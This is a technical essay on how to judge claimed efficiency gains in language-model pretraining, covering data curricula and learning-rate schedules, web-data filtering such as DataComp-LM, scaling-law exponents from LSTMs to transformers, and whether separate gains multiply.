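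A curriculum that shortens samples can also distort the learning-rate schedule. If the early steps contain fewer tokens, a schedule that counts steps lowers the rate before the model has trained on enough text. The team avoided this by basing the decay on tokens instead of steps.

The sixfold figure from Pouransari and colleagues compares finished models of equal quality, but it is hard to apply to other training runs. It combines steps that use less compute with a more than fourfold saving in text. At 1.1 trillion tokens, the model had been trained on about 2,700 tokens per parameter, more than a hundred times the usual compute-optimal ratio. The baseline was by then improving so slowly that a modest improvement in score translated into a huge saving. A developer with that much compute would normally train a larger model. For runs of up to 275 billion tokens, the paper reports a more than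 twofold saving in text.

Training on short sequences before long ones accounts for only part of the improvement. In tests of a 1-billion-parameter model trained on 103 billion tokens, the standard method averaged 51.5 percent on 14 benchmarks. Preventing tokens from attending to unrelated documents raised this to 52.4. Splitting documents by length, with no curriculum, gave 53.8, and adding a short-to-long curriculum gave 54.4. The order therefore contributed 0.6 of the 2.9 points, and repeated runs typically varied by about 0.3. It mattered more for questions about several long documents, where the score rose from 23.0 to 28.0.

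Each step also took 20 percent less time than with fixed sequences of 8,192 tokens, a 1.25x speedup. That saving comes from having many short sequences, whatever their order. A baseline with sequences of 2,048 tokens took the same time per step.

### Saving the best text for last

Feng and colleagues ran one of the cleaner tests of late-stage data. They trained two 8-billion-parameter models on the same trillion tokens, one in random order and the other in two phases. The average score was 51.1 percent with random order and 52.9 percent with two phases, so the advertised 3.4 percent is a relative increase, equivalent to 1.7 percentage points.

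Almost all of the gain came from maths and code, which the final phase of training concentrated on. The score on GSM8K, a set of school maths problems, rose from 30.9 to 40.3, and the score on coding tests rose from 35.6 to 38.3. The score on MMLU, which measures general knowledge, slipped from 56.5 to 56.3.

The researchers did not train a longer random-order run to see when it would catch up, but their other results allow a very rough conversion. When they trained a two-phase model on 1.7 trillion tokens instead of 1 trillion, its average score rose by 1.0 point, or by 2.2 points with a mix that repeated the best data less often. At those rates, a gain of 1.7 points would be equivalent to somewhere between 1.5x and 2.5x as much training compute. On MMLU alone, there would be no saving. The researchers also used the same benchmarks to choose the data mix and the length of the final phase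 (40 percent of training worked best), which probably inflates the result a little.

They went on to train a model with 25 billion parameters, and another on 15 trillion tokens. Both did well, but neither had a counterpart trained on data in random order, so they don't show how much the order contributed at larger scale.

### Why learning-rate decay weakens late data

Each update to the parameters is partly useful signal and partly noise from the particular text sampled. Lowering the learning rate reduces the noise, but it also reduces how much the model learns from the signal. A curriculum that ends with the best text therefore uses it when the updates are smallest.

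If the learning rate falls in a straight line from its peak to zero over the whole run, the last tenth of the text gets only 1 percent of the total step size, and the last 40 percent gets 16 percent. Many developers now use a warmup-stable-decay schedule. As *Replaying pre-training data improves fine-tuning* (2026) describes it, the rate rises to its peak, stays there for most of the run, then falls to zero. If the fall takes up the last tenth, that tenth gets about 5 percent of the total. These shares are only a rough guide to influence, because late text is also followed by less training that could overwrite its effect.

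Luo and colleagues tested the conflict using models with 1.5 billion parameters, trained on 30 billion tokens. The table shows the average over eight benchmarks. The cosine schedule lowers the learning rate along a smooth curve throughout training.

| Learning rate | Random order | Worst to best |
|---|---|---|
| Cosine decay | 49.13 | 49.73 |
| Warmup-stable-decay | 50.56 | 50.34 |
| Constant, with averaged checkpoints | 49.94 | 50.95 |

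Sorting added one point when the learning rate stayed constant, but had no clear effect with the warmup-stable-decay schedule. A study that used only cosine decay would have reported a gain of 0.6 points from sorting, but would not have shown that random order with a different schedule scored higher than sorted order with cosine decay.

The proposed remedy is to keep the learning rate higher and reduce the noise by averaging the last six checkpoints, giving more weight to recent ones. The noise pushes each checkpoint in a somewhat different direction, so averaging cancels much of it while the updates stay large. This beat the best ordinary baseline by only 0.4 points. Also letting the rate fall to about a third of its peak raised the lead to 1.64 points. That lead is in final score at an equal budget. The study doesn't estimate the equivalent saving in compute, and its models were far smaller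 than current ones.

At least one other team has adopted a version of the method. *Puro-2B* (2026), which trained a small model on consumer graphics chips, sorted the text within each source, resumed training at a constant learning rate late in the run and averaged the checkpoints.

The *Index SLM Technical Report* (2026) describes a smaller experiment that supports the same conclusion. Its developers raised the share of curated text in the last tenth of training. This gave their best score, 38.1, with warmup-stable-decay, but with cosine decay the model did slightly worse than with no curated stage. If the warmup-stable-decay schedule decayed in a straight line, the last tenth received about 6 percent of the total step size, compared with about 2 percent under cosine.

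The end of the run may not be the best place for good text. *Predicting Training Re-evaluation Curves Enables Effective Data Curriculums for LLMs* (2025) tested this by retraining a model with the same high-quality text in a different tenth of training each time. The text worked best at the stage of training whose data had the lowest loss under a finished model. When the learning rate drops in sudden steps, this stage can come well before the end. The researchers can predict it from the optimizer settings, and they used the method to improve a model with 3.9 billion parameters trained on 900 billion tokens.

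The most direct evidence comes from *Data Schedules and Learning Rate Schedules Should Be Designed Together* (2026), which reports more than 250 runs. The main experiments trained a model with 630 million parameters on 200 billion tokens of web text, then on another 21 billion tokens that included a fixed amount of maths text. When the learning rate fell throughout this second stage, spreading the maths among web text gave a lower final loss on maths than keeping it all for the end. With a constant rate, pure maths at the end gave the lowest maths loss, but a higher loss on web text. A study that tries only one schedule can therefore favour either order, so the learning rate schedule is one of the settings to tune separately for each order.

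Loss on maths was lowest when the learning rate stayed high as maths was added and fell only near the end. For a sudden switch to a fixed mix, the best decay took up the last 40 percent of the period with maths for the dense model, and the last 20 percent for a mixture-of-experts model with 3 billion parameters. In all 19 sets of runs that varied the length of the decay, this late decay beat both a constant rate and a decay that began as soon as maths was added.

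## How to judge a data-selection claim

Choosing which web pages to train on has saved more compute than changing their order. In controlled comparisons, a strict filter roughly halves the compute needed to reach a given benchmark score, and a full series of cleaning steps cuts it by a factor of about three or four. These savings were measured at budgets near 10^22 FLOP and may shrink in much larger runs, because a strict filter leaves less text to train on and large models can learn from much of what it removes.

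### From web pages to training text

Most training text comes from Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages. Li, Fang and colleagues (2024), in *DataComp-LM*, turned it into the DCLM dataset in four steps:

1. Extraction. A program pulls the readable text out of each page. Replacing Common Crawl's own extracted text with that of a better program raised the average benchmark score of a small model by more than three points.
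2. Rules. Simple tests remove spam, repetitive pages and text in other languages. One rule drops any document that contains fewer than two common English words such as "the", "of" and "with".
3. Deduplication. A program keeps a record of the passages it has processed and removes later copies.
4. Classification. A small classifier scores each document by its words and word pairs, after training on about 400,000 documents, half of them examples of good text and half random web pages. The team kept the top tenth.

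Very little text remains after this filtering. *A Bitter Lesson for Data Filtering* (Mohri, Duchi and Hashimoto, 2026) applied similar steps to a random sample of Common Crawl. The rules alone left 13 percent of the tokens, and the full pipeline left 2.1 percent.

The results depend heavily on which text the classifier is trained to treat as good. A model with 7 billion parameters scored 41.0 when the good text was instruction-following examples and popular Reddit explanations, compared with 35.7 when it came from Wikipedia. People are poor judges of which documents make good training data. Li and colleagues asked 16 AI students and professors to rate about 500 documents, and the filter that best matched their ratings produced worse training data than several that matched them less well.

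A training step takes the same compute whatever the text is about, so if better text lets a model of fixed size reach the same score on half as many tokens, it halves the training compute. Filtering also uses compute. Wang, Fu and colleagues (2025) estimate in *Ultra-FineWeb* that scoring 15 trillion tokens with a language model takes about 6,000 hours on H100 chips, not far below the 7,300 hours of the largest standard run in *DataComp-LM*. A simple word-based classifier takes 1,000 hours on a machine with 80 ordinary processors. Developers can reuse the filtered text in many runs.

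### Choosing a fair test

If two models are trained on different datasets, measuring each model's loss on text like its own training data can't show which dataset is better. A model trained and tested on near-identical product listings would have a very low loss and be almost useless. Testing both models on the same text from a third source removes that problem, but the result then depends on which dataset that text resembles more.

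Most researchers therefore use benchmarks, which can favour a filter in the same way. Wang and colleagues trained models with 1.2 billion parameters on 100 billion tokens each. The model trained on FineWeb, a large public web dataset, averaged 42.3 percent on nine English tests. The average was 44.6 percent with FineWeb-Edu, the part of FineWeb that a classifier rates as educational, and 45.9 percent with their own selection, Ultra-FineWeb. Two sets of school science questions, ARC-Easy and ARC-Challenge, account for two thirds of Ultra-FineWeb's gain over FineWeb. The average gain on the other seven tests was 1.5 points, and the score on one of them, HellaSwag, fell slightly. The good examples for Ultra-FineWeb's classifier included textbooks and synthetic educational text, so a large improvement on school questions is unsurprising.

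The same two models can also show a large gain or none, depending on how the test is scored. Li and colleagues compared two 7-billion-parameter models on MMLU, one trained on FineWeb-Edu and the other on the DCLM dataset. The models did about equally well when graded by the probability of the full answer text, but the DCLM model led by almost 10 points when graded by only the probability of the answer's letter.

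### What DataComp-LM measured

Models from different laboratories differ in much more than their data. To isolate the effect of data, Li and colleagues fixed the model and training settings at each of five compute budgets, from 2 × 10^19 to 1.1 × 10^22 FLOP, and varied only the text. Their pool contained 240 trillion tokens, taken from all of Common Crawl before 2023. They ran 416 experiments and scored the models on up to 53 tasks. Their core score covers 22 of these tasks and is rescaled so that guessing gives 0 and a perfect result 100.

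Gundlach and colleagues take two figures from this work, a 10x gain for the DCLM dataset and a range of at most 3x among most older web datasets. The published scores allow a rough check of both. With the model size fixed at 7 billion parameters, doubling the training text from 138 to 276 billion tokens raised the core score by 3.2 points on FineWeb-Edu and by 4.8 on the DCLM dataset. A one-point gain is therefore equivalent to about 15 to 24 percent more compute.

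Models trained on four older datasets, C4, Dolma, RedPajama and RefinedWeb, scored between 34.2 and 36.9 at 5.7 × 10^21 FLOP. By that conversion, the best dataset needs 1.5 to 1.8 times less compute than the worst, well within 3x.

The controlled runs give less support to the 10x figure. Under the same training settings as those four, the classifier-filtered text scored 41.0, a gain of 2.7x to 4.4x over C4, the weakest of them. That gain includes every improvement in the pipeline. In a separate test, the classifier step alone raised the score from 39.7 to 44.1, a gain of 1.9x to 2.6x. With a lower learning rate, the same step added only 2.7 points, or less than 2x. So even for data, the gain depends on how well the researchers tuned the training run.

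Comparisons between whole models show larger savings. Each row of the next table compares a model trained on the DCLM dataset with one that used more compute, and lists the DCLM model's score first. Falcon is the model RefinedWeb was built for.

| DCLM model and rival | Rival's extra compute | Core score | MMLU | All 53 tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 138 billion tokens, against FineWeb-Edu | 2x | 44.1 / 41.9 | 38.3 / 37.3 | 25.0 / 24.5 |
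| 138 billion tokens, against Falcon 7B | 7x | 44.1 / 44.1 | 38.3 / 27.4 | 25.0 / 25.1 |
| 276 billion tokens, against Llama 2 7B | 7x | 48.9 / 49.2 | 50.8 / 45.8 | 31.8 / 34.1 |
| 2.6 trillion tokens, against Llama 3 8B | 6.6x | 57.1 / 57.6 | 63.7 / 66.2 | 45.4 / 46.3 |

Only the first row is a controlled comparison, because Li and colleagues trained both models themselves. It shows a gain of more than 2x over a strong recent dataset. The gain over Falcon is about 7x on the core score and must be larger on MMLU, so a 10x gain over an older model is plausible on that one test. But Falcon's developers also used a different training recipe.

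The paper's headline figure, the 6.6x in the last row, needs correcting because Meta trained Llama 3 8B on 15 trillion tokens, far more than is efficient for a model of that size. By the Chinchilla formula, a run with a better balance between model size and data could have reached the same loss with about half the compute, while the DCLM model's run wasted only about a sixth of its compute. Comparing two well-balanced runs would reduce the saving to roughly 4x. The last DCLM model also had code and maths text added to its training data, and it still scored slightly below Llama 3 8B on all three measures.

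On benchmarks, data selection exceeds the twofold ceiling at around 10^22 FLOP if the whole pipeline counts as one change. The classifier step alone gives close to 2x. Both figures are probably a little high, because the researchers chose the filter by its scores on the same tasks and could not test how much scores vary between repeated runs. They did check for leaked test questions, and removing text that overlapped with MMLU and HellaSwag did not lower the scores on either.

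### Newer filters

The more recent papers report better scores but seldom a compute saving. Wang and colleagues test candidate text by mixing it into the last stage of training for a nearly finished model and measuring the improvement. This test takes about 110 chip-hours instead of 1,200, and they used it to choose the examples for their classifier.

They also predict that using Ultra-FineWeb in a training mix would raise the scores of a model with 8 billion parameters after 8 trillion tokens, from 71 to 86 percent on MMLU and from 26 to 59 percent on a test of competition maths. They extrapolate from models with at most 0.8 billion parameters. The predicted run would use more than 1,600 times the compute of the largest of these, so the predictions are weak evidence of a gain at that scale.

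*TBDFiltering* (2026) tested another filter by training Gemma 3 models of several sizes on 172 billion tokens. The filtered text gave significantly better results on eight tasks than a random sample from the same web datasets. It also did better than text chosen by the FineWeb-Edu method, but the paper calls that comparison inconclusive because the two methods used different language models to score the documents. Because a random sample is an easy baseline to beat, a new filter should be compared with the best existing one, using the same model to score documents for both.

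### When the good text runs out

Which dataset scores higher can depend on how long the model is trained. Wang and colleagues note that FineWeb-Edu beat FineWeb on HellaSwag after 8 billion tokens, but FineWeb was ahead on that and several other tests after 380 billion. Li and colleagues found more stability across model sizes. Ten datasets' scores at 2.8 billion parameters had a correlation of 0.98 with their scores at 6.9 billion, and scores at 412 million parameters still had a correlation of 0.84.

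But their design could not show the effect of a shortage of text, because the pool held about 57 tokens of raw text for each training token at every budget. A filter that keeps 2.1 percent of the pool still leaves 1.2 tokens for each one needed, so no model has to repeat much text.

The largest developers have no such surplus. Mohri and colleagues put the largest pretraining runs at about 5 × 10^26 FLOP. By the usual rule of 20 tokens per parameter, such a run needs about 41 trillion tokens. The DCLM dataset has 3.8 trillion, so the model would have to train on it about eleven times. Most of those tokens also aren't distinct, since a stricter search for near-copies would remove 85 percent of the documents, though Li and colleagues saw no sign that the copies did harm.

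Muennighoff and colleagues, whose study Mohri and colleagues summarise, found that the benefit of repeating data declines after about four passes. Fang and colleagues found in 2025 that a model trained on repeated good text can beat one trained on the same amount of loosely filtered text when compute is limited. A developer therefore has to weigh a tenth pass through good documents against a first pass through worse ones. Goyal and colleagues experimented with models that handle images and text, and concluded that the filter should become looser as the compute budget grows.

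### Training on everything

Mohri and colleagues tested the extreme case of no filtering. They took a random sample of 670 million tokens from the DCLM pool and made five filtered versions of it, ranging from a mild rule that kept half the text to the full DCLM pipeline. To find the best result each dataset could give with unlimited compute, they trained models with 15 million to 1 billion parameters on each version for many different durations, repeating the text as needed.

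They measured loss on three shared evaluation sets: C4, FineWeb-Edu and a collection of synthetic documents. All three are cleaner than raw web pages, which should favour the filters.

The unfiltered text was the worst choice at small budgets and the best at the largest. Models with at least 330 million parameters eventually did better on it than on any filtered version. The smallest model showed signs of this only against the strictest filter. The compute-equivalent gain from filtering therefore starts above one, falls to one where the loss curves cross and then drops below one. The gain is undefined once training on the filtered text can no longer lower the loss.

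The team also added text much worse than ordinary web pages: documents with their words in random order. This made small models worse, but at 330 million parameters, most of the models with the added text overtook the one without it after about 11 billion training tokens. A scrambled sentence about the capital of France still has "France" and "Paris" close together, so a model can learn something from it.

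A simplified mathematical model suggests why size matters. Suppose the data contain several unrelated patterns, some useful and some junk, and a linear model has room for only r of them. If σ_j measures how much the j-th largest pattern contributes, the lowest possible error is:

error = unavoidable noise + Σ σ_j², summed over all j > r

The model does best by keeping the largest patterns and dropping the rest. If the model is small, common junk can push out rare but useful patterns. If r is large enough to hold every pattern, the sum is zero and the junk does no harm. Real transformers are far more complicated, but this matches what the small and large models did.

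False text is a different matter, because a model trained often on the claim that Copenhagen is the capital of France will learn it. In a brief search for web documents related to MMLU questions on four subjects, the team found more than ten times as many documents supporting the right answer as contradicting it.

These results are not a reason for developers to stop filtering now. For models with a billion parameters, unfiltered text overtook RefinedWeb after one pass through the sample of 670 million tokens, but it took about ten passes through a sample of 10 billion. A sample 15 times as large thus needed about 150 times as much training. Extending the trend to all 240 trillion tokens, Mohri and colleagues predict that unfiltered text would overtake RefinedWeb at around 10^30 FLOP, some 2,000 times the compute of the largest runs. That pool is 24,000 times larger than any they tested,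 so the prediction could easily be off by a factor of ten or more. It also applies only to dense models and to RefinedWeb's fairly mild filtering rules. The researchers expect filtering to remain important wherever compute is limited.

Some evidence, however, suggests that a good enough filter could become more valuable with scale. According to Gundlach and colleagues, Sorscher and colleagues found in 2022 that with the right method of discarding data, loss can fall exponentially as the dataset grows, which is much faster than a power law. The web filters described here have not shown this effect.

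### Is most progress data progress?

The AI researcher Beren Millidge argues that better data has driven most of the progress in language models. Patel and Han reach a similar conclusion from their 12x gain on benchmarks. The *DataComp-LM* results make this plausible, because a few years of work on web text produced a larger saving than any single component in the small transformer tests.

The main objection to data-selection claims is that benchmark gains overstate the improvement. Mohri and colleagues cite Saada and colleagues (2025), who found that filtering with a quality classifier can raise benchmark scores without lowering loss, even when loss is measured on text considered high quality. Part of the gain may therefore come from steering the model towards the subjects and style of the tests.

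Given this objection, the gain is probably smaller than it looks, but still real. The DCLM dataset's lead holds across a broad set of tasks, and answering more questions correctly is useful whatever the model's loss on other text. But a saving measured this way applies only to the abilities tested. Li and colleagues designed their filter around language understanding and acknowledge that their models lagged in code and maths.

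## How to check whether a gain holds at larger scale

A saving measured in small training runs stays the same in large ones only if the old and new methods improve with compute at the same rate. Researchers check this by fitting a scaling law to each method and comparing the exponents. The best-known gain that grows with scale came from the switch from LSTM networks to transformers. Gundlach and colleagues measured it at 7.9x in tiny models and estimated from their fitted curves that it exceeds 1,000x at 1.3 × 10^22 FLOP. Some of this growth is probably real, but a small error in the exponents could change the larger figure by a factor of ten.

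### Parallel and diverging curves

On logarithmic axes, each method's frontier is roughly a straight line once the loss floor is subtracted, and its exponent sets the slope:

old method: R = A × C^(−a)

new method: R = B × C^(−b)

To match a new model trained with budget C, the old method needs a larger budget C′. Setting the two losses equal gives the gain:

C′ / C = (A/B)^(1/a) × C^(b/a − 1)

If the exponents are equal, the last factor is 1 and the gain is the same at every budget. The gain grows with compute if b is larger than a and shrinks if b is smaller.

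The next table shows an invented example. The old method has an exponent of 0.10. Two new methods each save half the compute at 10^18 FLOP, but one has the same exponent as the old method and the other has an exponent of 0.11.

| Training compute | Old method's reducible loss | New method, exponent 0.10 | Gain | New method, exponent 0.11 | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10^18 FLOP | 2.00 | 1.87 | 2.0x | 1.87 | 2.0x |
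| 10^20 FLOP | 1.26 | 1.18 | 2.0x | 1.12 | 3.2x |
| 10^22 FLOP | 0.80 | 0.74 | 2.0x | 0.68 | 5.0x |
| 10^24 FLOP | 0.50 | 0.47 | 2.0x | 0.41 | 8.0x |

The steeper method's gain quadruples, although its loss is never more than 0.07 below the other new method's. With an exponent of 0.09, the gain would disappear by 10^21 FLOP, and beyond that the new method would need more compute than the old one. Both patterns seem to occur in practice, since mixture-of-experts gains appear to grow with compute while the gain from filtering data shrinks.

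Estimates of progress based on released models usually assume that better algorithms save the same proportion of compute at every scale. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) does so in its main analysis, which fits a line relating a model's capabilities to the logarithm of its training compute and assumes that better algorithms shift the line without changing its slope. The paper notes that better algorithms could also make the line steeper, but leaves that case to future work.

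### Fitting and comparing the exponents

The test needs runs of both methods over several orders of magnitude of compute, because a short range leaves the exponent uncertain. A 1 percent error in the reducible loss at one end of the range changes the exponent by about 0.004 when the range covers one order of magnitude, and by about 0.001 when it covers four.

Both methods also need tuning at every scale. *How Model Growth, Recursion, and Boundary Operators Influence Scaling Exponents* (2026) fits a separate training recipe for each architecture, so that a badly scaled hyperparameter is not mistaken for a change of slope. *Tune the Baseline First* (2026) shows how misleading a comparison can be without this tuning, using two ways of applying weight decay with the Muon optimizer. When both versions used the same fixed product of learning rate and weight decay, the newer one appeared to have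 a large advantage that shrank as the models grew. The fixed value was too high for both versions but hurt the older one more, and it was closer to the best value in larger models. Tuning the product for each version removed about nine tenths of the advantage, and the rest grew with model size. That growth is uncertain because the trend rests on three model sizes, the largest with only 15 million active parameters.

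The choice of loss floor affects the slope too. In the Chinchilla formula, the reducible loss has an exponent of 0.154, but the total loss, which includes the floor, has a slope of 0.067 at 10^19 FLOP and 0.032 at 10^22. *Logarithmic-time Schedules for Scaling Language Models with Momentum* (2026) surveys published exponents and includes one of about 0.05 from a fit without a floor. Exponents from different papers are therefore comparable only if the papers treated the floor the same way. Within one experiment, a floor set too low makes the better method's curve appear to flatten first, which can hide a growing gain.

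One way to account for uncertainty is to fit the data twice. *Olmo Hybrid* (2026) fits a Chinchilla-type law to three architectures, first with all five constants free for each and then with both exponents fixed at 0.22 for all three. It also refits the laws to random resamples of the data to get 95 percent intervals for the constants. If shared exponents predict the losses about as well as free ones, the data give no reason to think that the gain changes with scale. A harder test is to leave the largest runs out of both fits and see which fit predicts them better.

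Two model sizes are too few to show whether a gain holds at larger scale. Sanderson and colleagues trained small models at two scales and sorted techniques into compute-independent and compute-dependent ones. The techniques they called compute-dependent made the smaller models worse and matched the baseline in the larger ones. Josephson (2025) explains in *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities?* that he and the rest of the team relied partly on the literature for this classification and did not test at many scales. Multi-query attention, one of the compute-dependent techniques, saves memory, which matters more in large models, but it doesn't reduce training compute (a gain of 1x). A technique can therefore be more useful at scale without changing the exponent.

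A gain may also change differently when a model is trained for longer than when model size and training text increase together. For the Muon variant that saved 20 to 30 percent at 1.2 billion parameters, Wen and colleagues found that the advantage over AdamW grew as they raised the amount of text from one to eight times the Chinchilla ratio, but this result covers only longer training at a fixed model size.

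Researchers disagree about how often the exponent changes. Liu and Gore (2026), in *Neural Scaling Universality*, argue that general features of current language models fix the exponents, whatever the details of the architecture or data. For example, they attribute the rate at which loss falls during training to the softmax function, which turns a model's scores into probabilities. On this view, most improvements change only the constant in front of the power law, so their gains stay the same at larger scale. The argument allows for a different kind of model with better exponents, so it does not rule out a change in exponent between LSTMs and transformers.

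### From LSTMs to transformers

Gundlach and colleagues compared a modern transformer, an early transformer and an LSTM. The modern transformer used rotary position encoding, SwiGLU and RMSNorm before each layer. The early transformer used older versions of those components and of the learning-rate schedule. The LSTM had one layer, which did better than two at both the smallest and largest sizes they tested. The transformers had between 1.6 and 29 million parameters, and the LSTMs had between 1.6 and 20.5 million.

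The team searched for the best learning rates at several sizes of each kind of model, then fitted a trend to set the rates for the other sizes. They trained on 40 tokens per parameter, twice the usual ratio, so that no run would stop before reaching the frontier. They then subtracted a loss floor of 1.9 and fitted a power law to the best runs from 10^16 FLOP upwards.

| Method | Exponent | Fall in reducible loss from ten times the compute |
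|---|---|---|
| Modern transformer | 0.093 | 19.3% |
| Early transformer | 0.089 | 18.5% |
| LSTM | 0.067 | 14.3% |

To reach a reducible loss of 3.4, the LSTM needed 7.9 times as much compute as the modern transformer. At a reducible loss of 2.5, the ratio was 29. With the floor added back, these are total losses of 5.3 and 4.4. The growth between the two readings follows from the exponents alone:

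(3.4 / 2.5)^(1/0.067 − 1/0.093) = 3.6

The published gains differ by a factor of 3.7, which agrees apart from rounding. But readers who calculate the gains from the paper's rounded constants will get about 6.8x and 24.6x, so it is better to quote the published gains than to recalculate them.

The reading at a loss of 3.4 is just below the compute range of the fits, and the LSTM reading at 2.5 is above that range. Based on the fitted exponents, an LSTM would need about 8 × 10^17 FLOP to reach 2.5, but the largest LSTM run used only about 10^17.

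The modern and early transformers have almost the same slope, and the team treats the gain between them as constant. But these runs are not precise enough to show whether the gain is constant or grows slowly, because a 1 percent error at one end of a short range can produce the 0.004 difference in slope. If that difference is real, the gain would grow by 11 percent with every tenfold increase in compute and nearly double between 10^16 and 10^22 FLOP. The slopes for AdamW and stochastic gradient descent were also similar, although training with stochastic gradient descent was less stable.

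Other evidence supports a large advantage for transformers. Droppo and Elibol found in 2021 that transformers also scaled more steeply than LSTMs on speech. Sanderson and colleagues compared training compute using the translation results in the 2017 paper that introduced the transformer. The best earlier English-to-German system took 7.7 × 10^19 FLOP to train, and a small transformer did at least as well with 3.3 × 10^18, a gain of 23x. On English-to-French, a larger transformer matched the best earlier system with 52 times less compute. Both earlier systems combined several models, which makes the savings look bigger. The curves from Gundlach and colleagues give a gain of 77x at 2017 budgets, higher than either translation result.

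### Whose budget the gain refers to

The gain between LSTMs and transformers at 1.3 × 10^22 FLOP depends heavily on which method gets that budget. According to the rounded constants, an LSTM would need about 1,400 times as much compute, or 1.8 × 10^25 FLOP, to match an early transformer trained with 1.3 × 10^22. If the LSTM gets the 1.3 × 10^22 instead, an early transformer can match it with about 5.6 × 10^19 FLOP, a gain of 234x.

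Both answers come from the same pair of lines, but the lines diverge and the larger gain is measured much further along them. The modern transformer's gain over the LSTM grows 2.4-fold for every tenfold increase in the transformer's budget, or 1.9-fold for every tenfold increase in the LSTM's.

Gundlach and colleagues use a formal definition that fixes the old method's compute budget. In their breakdown of historical progress, however, they attribute a gain of about 1,300x at 1.3 × 10^22 FLOP to the change from LSTMs to early transformers. This figure includes the gain from a better balance of model size and data, and it is close to the value with the transformer's budget fixed instead. Comparing it with another estimate requires converting both to the same convention.

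### How much the extrapolation can bear

The 1,300x figure comes from extending the transformer's line about five orders of magnitude beyond the experiments, and the LSTM's line about eight. Gundlach and colleagues tested how much this matters by making the gap between the exponents 25 percent wider or narrower while keeping the measured gain at 10^16 FLOP fixed. Their estimate of the total gain from all algorithmic improvements up to 2023, which is 3,360x in the current version of the paper, then ranged from 485x to 35,860x. When they didn't keep the measured gain fixed, the range was 17x to 2.16 million x, but changes that large would contradict the losses measured in the small runs.

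An error of 25 percent, or 0.0065, is quite possible in the 0.026 gap between the exponents of the modern transformer and the LSTM. The LSTM's frontier runs cover only about one order of magnitude, so its exponent would shift by 0.0065 if the reducible loss at the upper end were off by 1.5 percent, or about 0.04. Tuning can change an LSTM's loss by far more than that. Turning off dropout, which randomly disables parts of a network during training, lowered one small LSTM's loss from 6.5 to 5.9.

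The team found little earlier work on scaling LSTMs, while developers have spent years learning how to scale transformers. The team acknowledges that better settings at each size might narrow the gap. In the settings listed with the earlier version of the paper, the LSTM also learned from only 32 tokens at a time, while the transformers could use 128.

Anson Ho, who led the 2024 estimate that algorithms had become 22,000 times more efficient, finds it plausible that a few scale-dependent changes account for much of the measured progress, but does not want to rely heavily on one paper. In a post for Epoch AI, he calls the extrapolation over five orders of magnitude heroic and points out that the dependence on scale might itself change with scale. The experiments also leave out post-training, and the figure for data comes from other studies. Capabilities kept improving over the year before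 his post without much growth in training compute, and he thinks better data explains this more easily than scale-dependent gains do.

The paper's own revision shows how unstable the extrapolated figures are:

| Estimate | Earlier version | Current version |
|---|---|---|
| Largest LSTM | 11.2 million parameters | 20.5 million parameters |
| Gain over the LSTM at a loss of 5.3 | 6.3x | 7.9x |
| Gain over the LSTM at a loss of 4.4 | 26x | 29x |
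| LSTM to transformer at 2017 budgets | 91x | 77x |
| LSTM to early transformer with the older data balance, at 2023 budgets | 725x | 352x |

In the later version, the gains measured near the scale of the experiments rose slightly, while the extrapolated gain for 2023 fell by half. Larger LSTM runs may account for part of that drop. Posts by Epoch AI and Forethought still quote totals of more than 20,000x, which are from the earlier version and cover gains up to 2025. The first things to check in a claim about this paper are therefore which version it is based on and what year its total runs to.

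### From Kaplan's balance to Chinchilla's

A gain can also depend on scale without a simple change of exponent. In 2020, Kaplan and colleagues recommended putting most additional compute into larger models and relatively little into more text. In 2022, the Chinchilla study recommended increasing model size and the amount of text at about the same rate.

Gundlach and colleagues used the Chinchilla loss formula to calculate the gain from replacing Kaplan's rule with the best balance of parameters and tokens, without training any models. With 1.3 × 10^22 FLOP, Kaplan's rule gives a model of 50 billion parameters trained on 43 billion tokens, with a loss of 2.22. For the same compute, the formula gives a best balance of about 6 billion parameters and 370 billion tokens, with a loss of 2.12. A well-balanced model could reach 2.22 with 3.5 × 10^21 FLOP, so the gain is 3.7x.

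The same calculation at other budgets, with C as the compute of the model that follows Kaplan's rule, gives these gains:

| Training compute | Gain from Chinchilla's balance |
|---|---|
| 10^16 FLOP | 2.6x |
| 10^19 FLOP | 1.0x |
| 10^20 FLOP | 1.2x |
| 10^22 FLOP | 3.4x |
| 10^23 FLOP | 7.3x |
| 10^24 FLOP | 18x |

A team that tested the two rules at 10^16 and 10^19 FLOP would conclude that the gain disappears with scale, because the two rules recommend nearly the same model at around 10^19 FLOP. But at larger budgets, Kaplan's rule trains the model on too little text. The amount of text grows only as C^0.27, so the part of the loss that depends on text falls as C^(−0.076), about half as fast as the reducible loss of a well-balanced model.

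Kaplan's rule itself came from a faulty extrapolation. Later studies traced the error to small models, a parameter count that left out the embedding table, and a warmup period (the initial phase in which the learning rate rises) that was the same length in every run.

The 3.7x figure assumes that the Chinchilla constants are right and that developers followed Kaplan's advice until the Chinchilla rule appeared. Gundlach and colleagues say it is unclear which rule many developers used. A developer who had already trained on more text than Kaplan advised gained less.

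### How the baseline changes the rate of progress

If a gain grows with compute, models can appear to become more efficient every year without any new idea. Suppose a developer trains the same mixture-of-experts design each year with a larger budget. Gundlach and colleagues calculate that, given the historical growth in compute, the design's compute-equivalent gain over an LSTM would rise by about 63 percent a year. Its gain over a dense transformer would stay the same if mixture-of-experts saves a constant factor of two.

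The estimate of zero improvement assumes that the gain over dense models stays constant as compute increases. If the gain instead grows by about a quarter with each tenfold increase in compute, as the formula from Tian and colleagues implies, the apparent improvement would be about 15 percent a year, even though the developer has not changed the design.

The growing gain over the LSTM reflects a real difference in how the two kinds of model scale, and it helps explain how the field reached its present efficiency. But it has little bearing on what a new technique would save today. That saving should be measured against the method a developer would otherwise use, which at 10^25 FLOP would not be an LSTM.

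## How to check whether separate gains multiply

Researchers who combine published gains usually assume that they multiply, so that a 2x gain and a 3x gain give 6x together. The few experiments that test this assumption, all on small models, have found combined gains ranging from about a third of the product to slightly above it. The result depends partly on whether the researchers added each change to an old recipe or removed it from a new one. No published experiment appears to have tested mixture-of-experts, a new tokenizer and a curriculum both separately and together, so any combined figure for those three is a guess.

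### Training all four combinations

To test two changes, A and B, researchers train models with neither change, with A alone, with B alone and with both. They tune each version and compare the compute each one needs to reach the same loss. Suppose the model with neither change needs 6 × 10^19 FLOP, A alone needs 3 × 10^19 (a gain of 2x) and B alone needs 2 × 10^19 (3x). If the gains multiply, the model with both changes needs 1 × 10^19 (6x). If it needs 1.5 × 10^19, the combined gain is only 4x.

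Testing B alone matters because gains measured one on top of another always multiply. In the notation used for the compute-equivalent gain:

f_both(C) = f_A(C) × f_B-after-A(C / f_A(C))

The last term is the gain from adding B to a model that already has A, measured at the smaller budget the model needs with A. The equation is true by definition, but the gains are independent only if B saves as much after A as it does alone.

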